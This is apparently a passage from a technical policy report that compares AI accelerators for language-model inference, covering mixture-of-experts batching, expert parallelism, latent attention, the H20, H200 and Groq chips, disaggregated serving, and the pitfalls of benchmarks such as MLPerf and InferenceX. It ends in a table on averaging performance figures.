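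Yuan and Long call this the "MoE tax". Each expert gets only 8/256 of the batch, so the batch has to be 32 times as large for an expert to become compute-bound. On H100s with 8-bit weights, that means about 9,400 conversations instead of 295, and with 4-bit weights about 4,700. Their estimate that an eight-GPU server has room for about 2,200 conversations of 32,000 tokens looks much too high. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) puts DeepSeek-R1's KV cache at 68.6 kilobytes per token in 16-bit, so the 240 GB left beside the 4-bit weights would hold only about 100 such conversations. This strengthens their point, because a single server falls even further short of the batch size needed.

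In practice, tokens are also spread unevenly across experts. *Sieve* (2026) found that at a batch size of 256, 50.1% of the experts in one recent model and 56.6% in another were still memory-bound. In Mixtral, an older model, almost no experts were memory-bound at batch sizes of 64 and above. On newer chips, a workload needs even more operations per byte to become compute-bound. *LatentMoE* (2026) calculates a threshold of 1,250 operations per byte for a GB200 working in 4-bit.

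### Spreading the experts over many chips

Large providers get around this with expert parallelism, in which each chip holds only a few of the experts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on H100s with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1. For decode, 72 chips shared the experts. Each chip handled attention for its own 256 conversations, then sent each token to the chips holding the experts it needed. Together, the experts served 18,432 conversations at once, and each received an average of 576 tokens per step. The software split the batch in two to overlap communication with computation, so an expert processed about 288 tokens at a time, close to the H100's break-even point of 295.

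The effect on MFU is large. The figures below, for several DeepSeek deployments, are based on two operations per active weight per token and the dense 16-bit peak.

| Deployment | Tokens per second per eight GPUs | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s, 4-bit weights | 620 | 0.6% |
| LMSYS, pairs of H100 servers without expert parallelism | about 4,300 | 4% |
| DeepSeek's own service, 144 H800s | 14,800 | 14% |
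| vLLM, H200 cluster | 17,600 | 16% |
| LMSYS, 72 H100s with expert parallelism | 22,282 | 21% |

The H800 is a Chinese-market version of the H100 with the same arithmetic and memory but slower links, and vLLM is an open-source program for running models. Yuan and Long contrast the 0.6% with 20 to 25% on large clusters, which exaggerates the effect of scale. Their single-server figure comes from a community benchmark, and LMSYS got about seven times as much from each server with only two servers working together. On large clusters, the figure for DeepSeek's own service is well below 20%. Its conversations were also longer, at about 5,000 tokens compared with 2,000 in the LMSYS test.

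Expert parallelism made LMSYS's decode 5.2 times as fast on the same kind of chip, mostly because it left room for batches four times as large. The drawback was a slow response, at about 100 milliseconds per token. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading labs use wide expert parallelism in production. The arithmetic speed of their chips matters much more in decode than it would on a single server. However, even a chip that reaches 21% of its 16-bit peak is reaching only about 10% of its 8-bit peak.

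### Latent attention

Larger batches don't raise the arithmetic intensity of attention, because every conversation has its own KV cache. *The qs Inequality* (2026) points out that the attention work is largely the same in dense and mixture-of-experts models. In the original form of attention, the chip does only about one operation for each byte of cache it reads. Models such as Llama 3 raise this ratio by letting several attention heads, the parallel units that each compare tokens differently, share the same keys and values.

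DeepSeek's models go further with multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token in each layer for all 128 heads to share. The model can avoid unpacking the vectors at every step, which would take a lot of time and memory, by reordering its multiplications so that the heads work on the compressed vectors directly. According to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*, this raises the intensity to about 100 operations per byte. Using each vector for both halves of the attention calculation while it is on the processor doubles that to about 200. The H200's ridge point in 16-bit is 206, so attention comes close to using all of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

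Part of the increase in intensity comes from doing more arithmetic. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) compares DeepSeek's latent attention with a design in which groups of 16 heads share keys and values. Latent attention reads about 3.6 times fewer numbers but does 4.25 times as many operations, so its intensity is 15 times as high. On an H100 or H200, the extra operations use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. The H20 has a 16-bit ridge point of only 37, so latent attention makes it compute-bound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Together with SGLang* that the H20 also becomes compute-bound in practice when it serves DeepSeek-R1 at larger batch sizes.

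The smaller cache also leaves room for more conversations, which gives the experts more tokens. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* simulated 32 B200s with 8,192 tokens per conversation. The chips could hold 7,360 conversations with DeepSeek-R1 but only 3,328 with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, although Maverick has 40% fewer weights.

At that scale, the links between chips can become the limit. Tokens travel to their experts and back in each of DeepSeek-R1's 58 mixture-of-experts layers. With 128 conversations per chip, one transfer took 18 microseconds over Nvidia's NVLink connections and 152 over InfiniBand, a slower network that connects servers. Over a whole step, the transfers add about 2 milliseconds with NVLink or 18 with InfiniBand, unless the software can do other work during them. Popular experts also cause delays, because the other chips wait for the busiest one. LMSYS made decode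 2.5 times as fast by placing extra copies of popular experts on other chips, though it chose which experts to copy using data that matched the test.

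## Chips with unusual proportions of arithmetic and memory

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits, which at the time covered arithmetic throughput but not memory bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues, who serve DeepSeek-R1 on H20s at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, compare the H20 with the H800. The H20 has much lower arithmetic throughput and half the network bandwidth to other servers. But its links inside a server run at 900 GB/s, the same as the H100's, compared with 400 GB/s for the H800.

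The claim that the H20 beats the H100 by about 20% in inference comes from an article that Patel and colleagues published on 9 November 2023, when Nvidia had product samples but had not started mass production. The H20's bandwidth is 1.19 times the H100's, so the figure probably comes from the specifications rather than a test. In 2025, IFP's *The H20 Problem* repeated the claim as a general fact about inference, citing only that article. It notes in a footnote that the H100 is much better for pre-training, the main phase of training.

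One direct test found a smaller lead. BestHub, a site that reposts technical articles, describes a comparison of single chips running Llama 2 13B in 16-bit with a batch size of 16. The H20 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100, averaged over three combinations of prompt and answer length. This account is second-hand, but the result is plausible. Decode is memory-bound on both chips at such a small batch size, so the H20 should decode 1.19 times as fast, and its slower prefill reduces its overall lead.

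In large deployments of DeepSeek-R1, the H20 produces fewer tokens per second than the H800. When Zhang and colleagues ran decode on groups of 16 H20s with prompts of 4,096 tokens, each chip produced 675 tokens per second with 32 conversations and 714 with 48, so 50% more conversations added only 6% to the output. At 64 or more, the chips were too slow to meet Ant Group's limits on the time per token. Eight H20s produce about 5,700 tokens per second, compared with 14,800 for eight H800s in DeepSeek's own service. The chips explain only part of this gap, because DeepSeek spread the experts over 144 chips and Ant Group over 16.

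Ant Group also had the model draft several tokens ahead and check them together, which uses extra arithmetic to save memory reads. Drafting more tokens raised throughput by 21% with one conversation per chip, because the arithmetic units were partly idle, but lowered it by 18% with 32 conversations per chip.

Even for decode alone, the better chip depends on the model's attention. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese developer StepFun, estimates the lowest possible cost of decoding for several models and finds that the H20 is the cheapest chip for Qwen3 MoE 235B and the H800 for DeepSeek-V3. The difference comes largely from how much arithmetic each model does per byte of KV cache. The times below follow from the paper's figures for one token of output with 8,000 tokens of context, in 8-bit.

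| Model | Cache read (MB) | Attention operations (billion) | Time on H20 (ms) | Time on H800 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 MoE 235B | 789 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 288 | 147 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The H20 is slightly faster than the H800 for Qwen, whose attention is memory-bound on both chips, but it takes almost six times as long for DeepSeek's latent attention.

Developers can adapt a model to the chip. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) modifies latent attention so that a provider can run the same weights with either a compact cache and more arithmetic or a larger cache and less arithmetic. In single-chip timings of the attention code, the compact-cache version was faster on an H800, while the larger-cache version was faster on an H20-3e, a version of the H20 with 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. On eight H20-3e chips running a converted DeepSeek model, the larger-cache version raised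 throughput by 22 to 35% at equal batch sizes. Part of that gain came from splitting the cache across the chips. The conversion hardly changed the model's average score on eight tasks, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

The H20 trains models slowly because its arithmetic throughput is low. IFP estimates that about 2,700 H20s would need four to nine months for a training run of 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, the reported figure for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. IFP is concerned about the H20 because inference has become part of developing models. Developers use inference to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning.

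### The H100 and the H200

Comparing the H100 with the H200 comes closest to isolating the effect of memory. According to IFP, both use the same logic die, but the H100 has five stacks of HBM and the H200 has six stacks of a newer type.

The H100 and H200 have identical peak throughput only in their SXM versions, which sit on Nvidia's server boards. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) compares an H100 SXM with an H200 NVL and warns that they are not matched devices. The NVL is a plug-in card with lower peak throughput and a power limit of 600 watts, compared with 700 for the SXM.

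Nvidia advertises gains of 1.9 times on Llama 2 70B and 1.6 times on GPT-3 175B. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 H100 vs H200*, an independent comparison, finds much larger gains with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The table compares both sets of figures with the step-time formula's predictions for Llama 3 70B in 8-bit. The predictions for full memory assume 4,096 tokens per conversation. The SemiAnalysis figures are per chip.

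| Comparison | H100 (tokens per second) | H200 (tokens per second) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, one chip, one user | 48 | 69 | 1.4 |
| Formula, one chip, memory full | 590 | 3,590 | 6.1 |
| Formula, eight chips, memory full | 35,600 | 53,700 | 1.5 |
| NVIDIA, GPT-3 175B, eight chips | – | – | 1.6 |
| NVIDIA, Llama 2 70B, one chip | – | – | 1.9 |
| SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek-R1 at 45 tokens per second per user | 739 | 1,773 | 2.4 |
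| SemiAnalysis, at 71 | 281 | 974 | 3.5 |
| SemiAnalysis, at 97 | 154 | 758 | 4.9 |

The H200's predicted gain over the H100 is largest on a single chip with its memory full, where the H200 has room for seven times as many conversations. When eight chips are pooled, the predicted gain shrinks to little more than the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths. Nvidia's test with GPT-3 also used eight chips, with a batch size of 64 on the H100s and 128 on the H200s.

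Memory capacity also affects how many servers a model needs. DeepSeek-R1's 671 GB of weights fit on eight H200s but not on eight H100s, so running it on H100s takes at least two servers, connected by a slower network. That probably explains why the H200's lead grows when each user's tokens have to arrive faster, since delays between servers then take up more of each step.

The exact ratios are uncertain. SemiAnalysis notes that for some configurations with separate prefill and decode chips, throughput per chip is calculated by counting only one of the two groups. Another SemiAnalysis page, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, gives 74 tokens per second per chip at 50 tokens per second per user, about a tenth of what the comparison would suggest. The highest throughput per chip at any speed is 1,376 tokens per second for the H100 and, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, 2,965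 for the H200. Even that ratio, 2.2, is well above the bandwidth ratio of 1.43.

### Chips that keep the model in SRAM

For the H20 and H200, bandwidth at least predicts the direction of the difference in decode speed, but it is a poor guide to chips that store the whole model in SRAM. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPUs with several such designs, including Groq's first LPU and the Cerebras CS-3, a single processor made from an entire silicon wafer. An LPU has 24 times the H100's bandwidth, and the CS-3, at 21,000 TB/s, has about 6,300 times the H100's. Running Llama 3.1 8B with a small batch, Groq produced tokens 3.3 times as fast as the H100, and Cerebras 4.4 times as fast. Groq's result came from its online service, which can use many chips.

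Peak throughput is misleading here too, but in the opposite direction. An LPU's 16-bit peak is only 19% of an H100's, so ranking the chips by peak throughput would not suggest that Groq could serve a single user faster.

The main problem with the bandwidth figure is that it applies to very little memory. An LPU has only 0.23 GB, so storing Llama 3 70B's weights alone in 8-bit takes more than 300 LPUs. Golden and colleagues put the number of accelerators needed for Llama 3.1 70B at 2 to 576, depending on the platform.

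When hundreds of chips share a model, passing results between them takes much longer than reading the weights. Three hundred LPUs reading in parallel could read all 70 GB of weights in about 3 microseconds. More bandwidth inside each chip doesn't speed up the communication between chips. Golden and colleagues modelled Llama 3.1 70B for one user with a context of 128,000 tokens. Groq was among the platforms with the best combinations of decode speed and energy use when they assumed communication took no time, but not when they modelled communication realistically.

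Long conversations make the shortage of memory worse. The 43 GB cache for a 128,000-token conversation with Llama 3 70B would fill the memory of about 190 first-generation LPUs, and each additional conversation of that length would need another 190. A Cerebras wafer has more memory, at 44 GB, but in Golden and colleagues' model it did best at small batch sizes, while the H100, AMD's MI300 and Google's TPU became competitive as batches grew.

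Software is another obstacle, which neither ratio of hardware figures reflects. Golden and colleagues needed about a year and a half of coordination to deploy a Llama model on nine racks of Groq chips, and could then run only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand.

### Nvidia's use of Groq's chips

Nvidia has licensed Groq's technology and pairs the Groq 3 LPU with its own GPUs to get around the LPU's limited memory capacity. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck explains in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) that, in each layer during decode, the GPUs do the attention and keep the KV cache in HBM. They then send the intermediate results to the LPUs, which store the experts' weights in SRAM and do the multiplications with them. An LPU rack, called LPX, has 256 chips.

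Buck said that running a trillion-weight model on LPUs alone would take dozens of racks, because the LPUs would have to hold every user's cache as well as the weights. Nvidia's combination needs two LPX racks and one rack of 72 Rubin GPUs to reach about 1,000 tokens per second for each user. But two LPX racks hold only about 256 GB, a quarter of the space a trillion 8-bit weights take up, so either many of the weights stay on the GPUs or a model of that size needs more LPX racks.

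On 24 August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that LPX was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to adopt it. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, LPX generated 3,400 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B and a context of 100,000 tokens. If each token uses all 31 billion weights in 8-bit, LPX must read about 105 TB of weights per second at that speed. A single Groq 3 LPU has a rated bandwidth of 150 TB/s, but holding the weights takes at least 62 of them. The system therefore generates text very quickly while using only about 1% of those chips' combined bandwidth.

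Buck does not expect LPX to help with most inference. He said that Rubin GPUs alone could serve ordinary chatbots, recommendation systems and offline work, and that the LPUs were for a smaller market of agents that need very fast answers. A buyer without customers for such agents would gain little from the LPUs' bandwidth.

### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Many providers now run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, a setup called disaggregated serving. One group processes the prompt, builds the KV cache and sends it over a network to the other group, which generates the answer. This stops a long prompt from delaying other users' answers and lets the provider choose a different chip for each phase.

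A prefill chip can use cheaper memory. *SPAD* (2025) simulated an H100 with 40% less memory bandwidth and found that prefill took only 17% longer. Most of the delay came from smaller operations between the matrix multiplications, such as normalization. The paper proposes a prefill chip with 64 GB of memory, less than an H100 has, because the chip stores each KV cache only until sending it on.

Nvidia announced such a chip, Rubin CPX, in 2025. Lockwood, in *Rubin CPX*, lists a 4-bit throughput of 30 PFLOP/s, probably including sparsity, and 128 GB of GDDR7, a cheaper type of memory than HBM. Nvidia planned to release the chip at the end of 2026 but shelved it in March 2026 to concentrate on the LPU. Buck called it "still a good idea" for a later generation, and Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*, reports that it may return in 2028. Buck said decode came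 first because providers can already speed up prefill by adding ordinary GPUs, since the work is easy to divide. A dedicated chip would mainly make prefill cheaper.

Providers can also combine existing chips. Huawei's cloud service runs prefill on its Ascend 910B and decode on the newer 910C, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). The clearest figures for Nvidia's chips come from *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University. They measured how fast servers with eight H20s or eight H200s ran a trillion-weight model, then used a mathematical model to estimate a whole cluster's throughput. Prompts averaged 27,000 tokens and answers had 1,024.

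| Cluster of 96 chips | Servers for prefill | Servers for decode | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 H20s | 9 H20 | 3 H20 | 2.11 |
| 32 H200s and 64 H20s, all prefill on H200s | 4 H200 | 8 H20 | 2.45 |
| 32 H200s and 64 H20s, only long prompts on H200s | 4 H200 and 3 H20 | 5 H20 | 3.24 |

Many people regard the H20 as an inference chip, but with H20s alone, three quarters of the servers had to do prefill, because each server could decode about 3.3 times as many requests as it could prefill. Replacing a third of the H20s with H200s raised throughput by 54%, or by about 15% for the same money. The gain depended heavily on how the provider divided the work. When the H200s did all the prefill, they could not keep up, and the H20s had unused decode capacity.

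These figures also show that peak throughput ranks the H200 and H20 correctly for prefill, the phase where it should work best, but greatly exaggerates the difference between them. An H200 server processed the same mix of prompts about 2.6 times as fast as an H20 server, although its peak is 6.7 times as high. According to the paper, short prompts often leave arithmetic units waiting for memory or communication, which may account for part of the shortfall.

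Sending the KV cache takes time, which can cancel out the benefit of better-matched chips. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) modelled prefill on Nvidia A100s and decode on a rack of Groq chips. The combination was faster than either platform alone for most workloads, even over a 25-gigabit link, but not where the transfer took longer than the time Groq saved in decode. The amount of cache to send also depends on the model's design. For prompts of 32,000 tokens, *Prefill-as-a-Service* found that an eight-H200 server running MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 gigabits of cache per second. With MiMo-V2-Flash, which limits attention to nearby tokens in most layers, it produced less than 5.

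A specialised chip is also less flexible. In a cluster of identical chips, a provider can move servers from prefill to decode when customers send shorter prompts or ask for longer answers. A chip with cheap memory would be slow at decode, and an LPU has too little memory to take over much of the GPUs' work. A specialised chip's value to a provider therefore depends on the other chips in the cluster and on whether the mix of requests stays close to what the provider planned for.

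## Measuring delivered work with benchmarks

A benchmark measures delivered throughput directly. The tester fixes the model, the number format, the length of the prompts and answers, and the speed at which each user must receive tokens. They then run as many simultaneous requests as the chips can handle at that speed, and divide the total tokens per second by the number of chips. The required speed can change the result severalfold. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200*, a B200 produces 6,799 tokens per second when each user gets 30 tokens per second, and 1,598 when each gets 200.

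### Throughput against speed per user

Each result is therefore one point on a curve of throughput against speed per user. Larger batches raise throughput but make each user wait longer for the next token. The B200 loses about three quarters of its throughput as speed rises from 30 to 200 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives a steeper example, in which raising the speed per user tenfold cut throughput about 30-fold.

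The curves of two chips can cross. The table compares the B200 with AMD's MI355X, using figures from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI355X*. The MI355X has the same memory bandwidth as the B200, a 12% higher 8-bit peak and 1.6 times as much memory. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Each figure is for the best software and number format at that speed.

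| Tokens per second for each user | B200 (tokens per second per chip) | MI355X (tokens per second per chip) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6,799 | 1,134 |
| 50 | 4,610 | 1,608 |
| 75 | 3,172 | 4,027 |
| 100 | 2,685 | 3,616 |
| 150 | 2,146 | 1,568 |
| 200 | 1,598 | 413 |

At 100 tokens per second per user, the MI355X is 35% ahead. At 200, the B200 is almost four times as fast.

The MI355X's first two figures are too low. A setup that gives each user 75 tokens per second also satisfies users who need only 30 or 50, so the chip can produce at least 4,027 at both of those speeds. The first two figures come from 8-bit runs and the others from 4-bit runs, so probably nobody had tested a good 4-bit setup at the slower speeds. With this correction, the B200 still leads at 30 tokens per second per user, but its lead at 50 is at most 14%.

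SemiAnalysis counts prompt tokens as well as answer tokens, so about eight of every nine tokens in these totals come from prefill. Arithmetic speed therefore affects these totals more than it would affect a test of decode alone.

### MLPerf and InferenceX

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, which has separate suites for training and inference. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality, so a chip can't win by using a fast number format that makes the model learn badly. In the closed division of MLPerf Inference, participants run the same model on the same inputs and must stay close to a reference accuracy, but they choose their own software, batch size and, within limits, number format. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the suite as open-source and peer-reviewed.

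MLPerf Inference tests a few points on the curve. In the offline scenario, all requests are available from the start and there is no latency limit. In the server scenario, requests arrive over time and responses must meet latency limits, which are stricter in the interactive scenario. StorageReview's *NVIDIA sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 records with Blackwell Ultra platform* reports that 288 Nvidia GB300s running DeepSeek-R1 produced 2.49 million tokens per second offline and 1.56 million in the server scenario, or about 8,700 and 5,400 per chip.

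InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis started in 2025 as InferenceMAX, publishes whole curves and repeats its tests as software changes. It uses open-source programs such as vLLM and SGLang as well as chipmakers' own. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists nine Nvidia and AMD products, and InferenceX added Google's TPU in September 2026. SemiAnalysis argues that static benchmarks soon become obsolete and that participants often submit software built only for the test. An advantage of MLPerf's fixed rounds is that participants know the rules in advance and can check each other's results.

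### Measured ratios and datasheet ratios

The next table compares measured throughput per chip with two predictions from datasheets. The first two rows come from MLPerf's April 2025 round, as reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell AMD MI325X showdown MLPerf inference benchmarks*. The other rows come from InferenceX. A ratio above 1 means the chip named first has the higher figure. The peak ratios use dense 8-bit rates.

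| Chips | Model | Tokens per second for each user | Measured ratio | Peak ratio | Bandwidth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 / H100 | Llama 2 70B | no minimum | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| MI325X / H100 | Llama 2 70B | no minimum | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| H200 / H100 | gpt-oss 120B | 90; 143; 197 | 1.1; 1.1; 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| H200 / H100 | Llama 3.3 70B | 38; 58; 78 | 1.8; 2.1; 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| B200 / H200 | DeepSeek-R1 | 50; 89; 128 | 3.0; 1.8; 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
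| MI355X / H200 | DeepSeek-R1 | 45; 71; 97 | 1.2; 1.6; 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GB300 / H200 | DeepSeek-R1 | 57; 94 | 6.6; 7.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| MI300X / H200 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23; 34; 44 | 0.3; 0.3; 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Peak throughput predicts delivered work better when there is no required speed or the model fits easily in memory. In the MLPerf test, eight H200s were only 12% faster than eight H100s, while Nvidia advertises a 1.9-fold speedup for a single chip running the same model. Eight H100s together have enough memory for large batches, so arithmetic was probably the main limit. The H200's lead is also small in SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B H100 vs H200*. That model's 4-bit weights take up roughly 60 GB, so they fit on one H100.

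Bandwidth predicts delivered work better than peak FLOPs does when a large model has to answer quickly. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H200*, the B200's lead shrinks as the required speed rises, until it almost equals the bandwidth ratio. At 50 tokens per second per user, the B200 setup handles about 292 requests at once and the H200 setup about 73, a larger lead than either the bandwidth ratio or the peak ratio predicts. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 H100 vs MI355X*, the MI355X figures are also closer to the bandwidth ratio than to the peak ratio.

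Neither ratio fits the other comparisons well. The H200's lead over the H100 in SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* is closer to its 1.8-fold advantage in memory capacity. The GB300's much larger lead in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 GB300 vs H200* probably comes from the fast links among the 72 chips in its rack, which make it easier to spread a mixture-of-experts model across many chips.

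The MI300X is the clearest example of datasheets failing to predict delivered performance. It has higher peak FLOPs, more bandwidth and more memory than the H200, but in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — H200 vs MI300X* it delivers less than a third of the H200's throughput. The most likely reason is software, including how well it spreads the model over many chips.

Training results are harder to find. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X Examining Next Generation Enterprise AI Performance* (2025) reports that the MI355X had a 10% advantage over the B200 in MLPerf's test of fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, close to its 12% lead in 8-bit peak throughput. The report's aim is to explain why the MI355X outperforms the B200, so it is not a neutral source.

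### Accelerators of very different sizes

Throughput per chip is a poor basis for comparison when one chip is a whole wafer and another has 0.23 GB of memory. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden et al., April 2026) instead compares systems large enough to hold the model. It covers Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's first-generation Gaudi, and chips from the start-ups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova.

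For larger models, they relied on calculation. They worked out how much memory the weights and KV cache needed, then varied the number of chips and how the model was split across them. For each arrangement, they estimated the time and energy per token, first with no communication delay and then with a realistic one. They shortlisted a platform if every platform that beat it on one measure was worse on the other.

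Groq missed the shortlist for Llama 3.1 70B because of its communication overhead. The shortlist also changed with batch size, conversation length and model. For the 405-billion-weight version, for example, it included the H100 and MI300 as well as Cerebras, even with a single user.

The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was measured on real hardware where possible, but through online services for Groq and SambaNova. SambaNova's service took 49% as long per token as an H100, although its chip has 60% of the H100's bandwidth and lower peak FLOPs. As with Groq, the service may have used many chips.

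Golden and colleagues also tested whether software could explain the differences. Groq's speed did not change significantly across thirteen software versions released over six months. On the H100, turning off the latest software optimizations increased the time per token by a factor of up to 2.14. They concluded that hardware was the main cause of the gap between the two chips. That conclusion is reasonable for well-tuned software, but a factor of 2.14 is large compared with Groq's 3.3-fold lead.

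The paper's list of specifications mixes number formats. It gives the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s beside Groq's 16-bit peak of 188 TFLOP/s, which makes Groq's chip look about a tenth as fast as the H100 instead of a fifth. The mismatch affects the comparisons of power and chip area at equal peak throughput, but not the measured times.

### How benchmarks mislead

Software can improve much faster than hardware. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* reports that the MI355X's throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per chip in 26 days, while the speed per user also rose. The first result was therefore almost useless as a measure of the chip. Untuned software can also lower older chips' results on new models. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, the H100's generation does badly on Kimi K3 partly because nobody had written tuned code for that combination.

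A benchmark result may be misleading if a chip scores lower than an inferior version of it. The B300 has the same 8-bit peak and bandwidth as the B200 and more memory, but SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports 1,779 tokens per second for the B300 at 50 tokens per second per user, less than half the B200's 4,610. SemiAnalysis had tested 129 configurations on the B300 and 350 on the B200.

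Results on the same page can also come from different months. SemiAnalysis ran its H100 tests of DeepSeek-R1 in February 2026 and continued testing the B200 until August. The B200's 7- to 10-fold lead in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100* may therefore partly reflect newer software, in addition to the H100's shortage of memory for this model. Even established models keep getting faster. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports Nvidia's figure of a 1.5-fold gain on Llama 3.1 405B in the server scenario.

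Two tests can rank the same systems in opposite order. In a test that AMD commissioned, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that an MI300X system running DeepSeek-R1 peaked at about 4,100 output tokens per second, compared with 3,250 for an H200 system. In later InferenceX tests, the H200's throughput was more than three times the MI300X's. The two tests used different software and compared the systems at different speeds per request. At their peaks in the first test, the systems produced about 5 to 7 tokens per second for each request, while InferenceX compared them at 23 to 44.

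Results that rely on special tuning are hard to judge because customers may not have access to it. On eight B200s, a program called TileRT gave a single user 340 tokens per second with GLM-5.1 in 8-bit. The best conventional result in that format was 114 tokens per second, on the newer B300. But TileRT handles only one request at a time on each server and supports few models. Xiaomi and the Chinese developer Z.ai use TileRT in production, whereas SemiAnalysis notes that AMD's ATOM software, which appears in some InferenceX results, is not yet used in production. It is reassuring when several companies get similar results. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that AMD's partners came within 4% of AMD's own MLPerf results.

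Shorter number formats can raise a chip's benchmark score while making the model's answers worse. MLPerf limits this by requiring a minimum accuracy. A ranking that uses each chip's fastest format may compare a 4-bit model on one chip with an 8-bit model on another. For example, SemiAnalysis reports that the B200 had up to 3.65 times the H200's performance per dollar on GLM-5. The newer chip generation accounted for a factor of about 1.2 at the peak, and most of the rest came from using a 4-bit version of the model.

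Measured throughput per chip also depends on which chips are counted. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs MI355X* shows the two chips tied at about 7,900 tokens per second per chip in 4-bit, at a speed of 87 tokens per second per user. The separate pages for these chips give roughly 2,700 to 4,000 per chip at similar per-user speeds, possibly because SemiAnalysis leaves out either the prefill or the decode chips when counting chips in some disaggregated setups.

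A benchmark can also measure a workload that few customers still run. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long sessions with AI agents now dominate production inference. Their new InferenceX test replays real coding sessions, with a median input of 140,000 tokens. Most of each prompt is already cached, so the result depends heavily on how well the system stores and moves KV caches. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 GB200 vs MI355X*, the GB200 delivers 1.5 times the MI355X's throughput at 93 tokens per second per user, although the two have almost the same peak 4-bit performance and bandwidth. SemiAnalysis still runs tests with fixed prompt lengths because they are a cleaner measure of the chips themselves.

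Some chips have no benchmark results. Kim, in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, reports that Google did not submit its TPU v7 to the April 2026 round, and that AMD submitted no results for DeepSeek-R1. Only Nvidia took part in every test. Companies can skip tests they expect to lose, so a missing result is hard to interpret. The H20 is not among the nine products that InferenceX lists, and Huawei's chips need separate estimates. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DABench-LLM*, note that buyers of less common accelerators for training often depend on the makers' own benchmarks.

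### The case for peak figures

Peak throughput avoids many of these problems. Anyone can look it up, and it stays the same when software improves. A benchmark takes much more work, with 350 configurations for one model on the B200.

Peak figures are also available before independent tests, which matters to anyone who has to decide about a chip before it ships. For example, The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that Google announced its eighth-generation TPUs in 2026 for release in late 2027.

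For a regulator, a low benchmark score is weak evidence that a chip is harmless, because better software may raise the score later. Software cannot raise a chip's arithmetic rate above its true peak, but a chip with a low peak, such as the H20, can still be fast at decode.

Datasheets also list memory bandwidth and capacity, which are as stable and easy to check as peak throughput. A comparison that included them would rank the H200 above the H100, which peak throughput alone cannot do. But it would not have predicted the MI300X's poor results with DeepSeek-R1, so a buyer choosing between chips with different software still needs a benchmark.

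## Combining several measurements into one score

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak throughput, but 1.19 times its memory bandwidth and 1.2 times its memory capacity. A buyer with a known workload can test both chips on it without combining these figures. Ranking the two chips or adding them into a total requires a rule for how much extra memory offsets lower throughput. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100s if the rule considers only throughput, and 1.19 if it considers only bandwidth.

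### Which average to use

Computer scientists argued about averages in the 1980s, when new vector machines ran some programs a hundred times as fast as others. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) gives an example with three computers and two programs that each perform 100 million floating-point operations. Speeds are in millions of operations per second.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
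|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean of speeds | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of speeds | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of speeds | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

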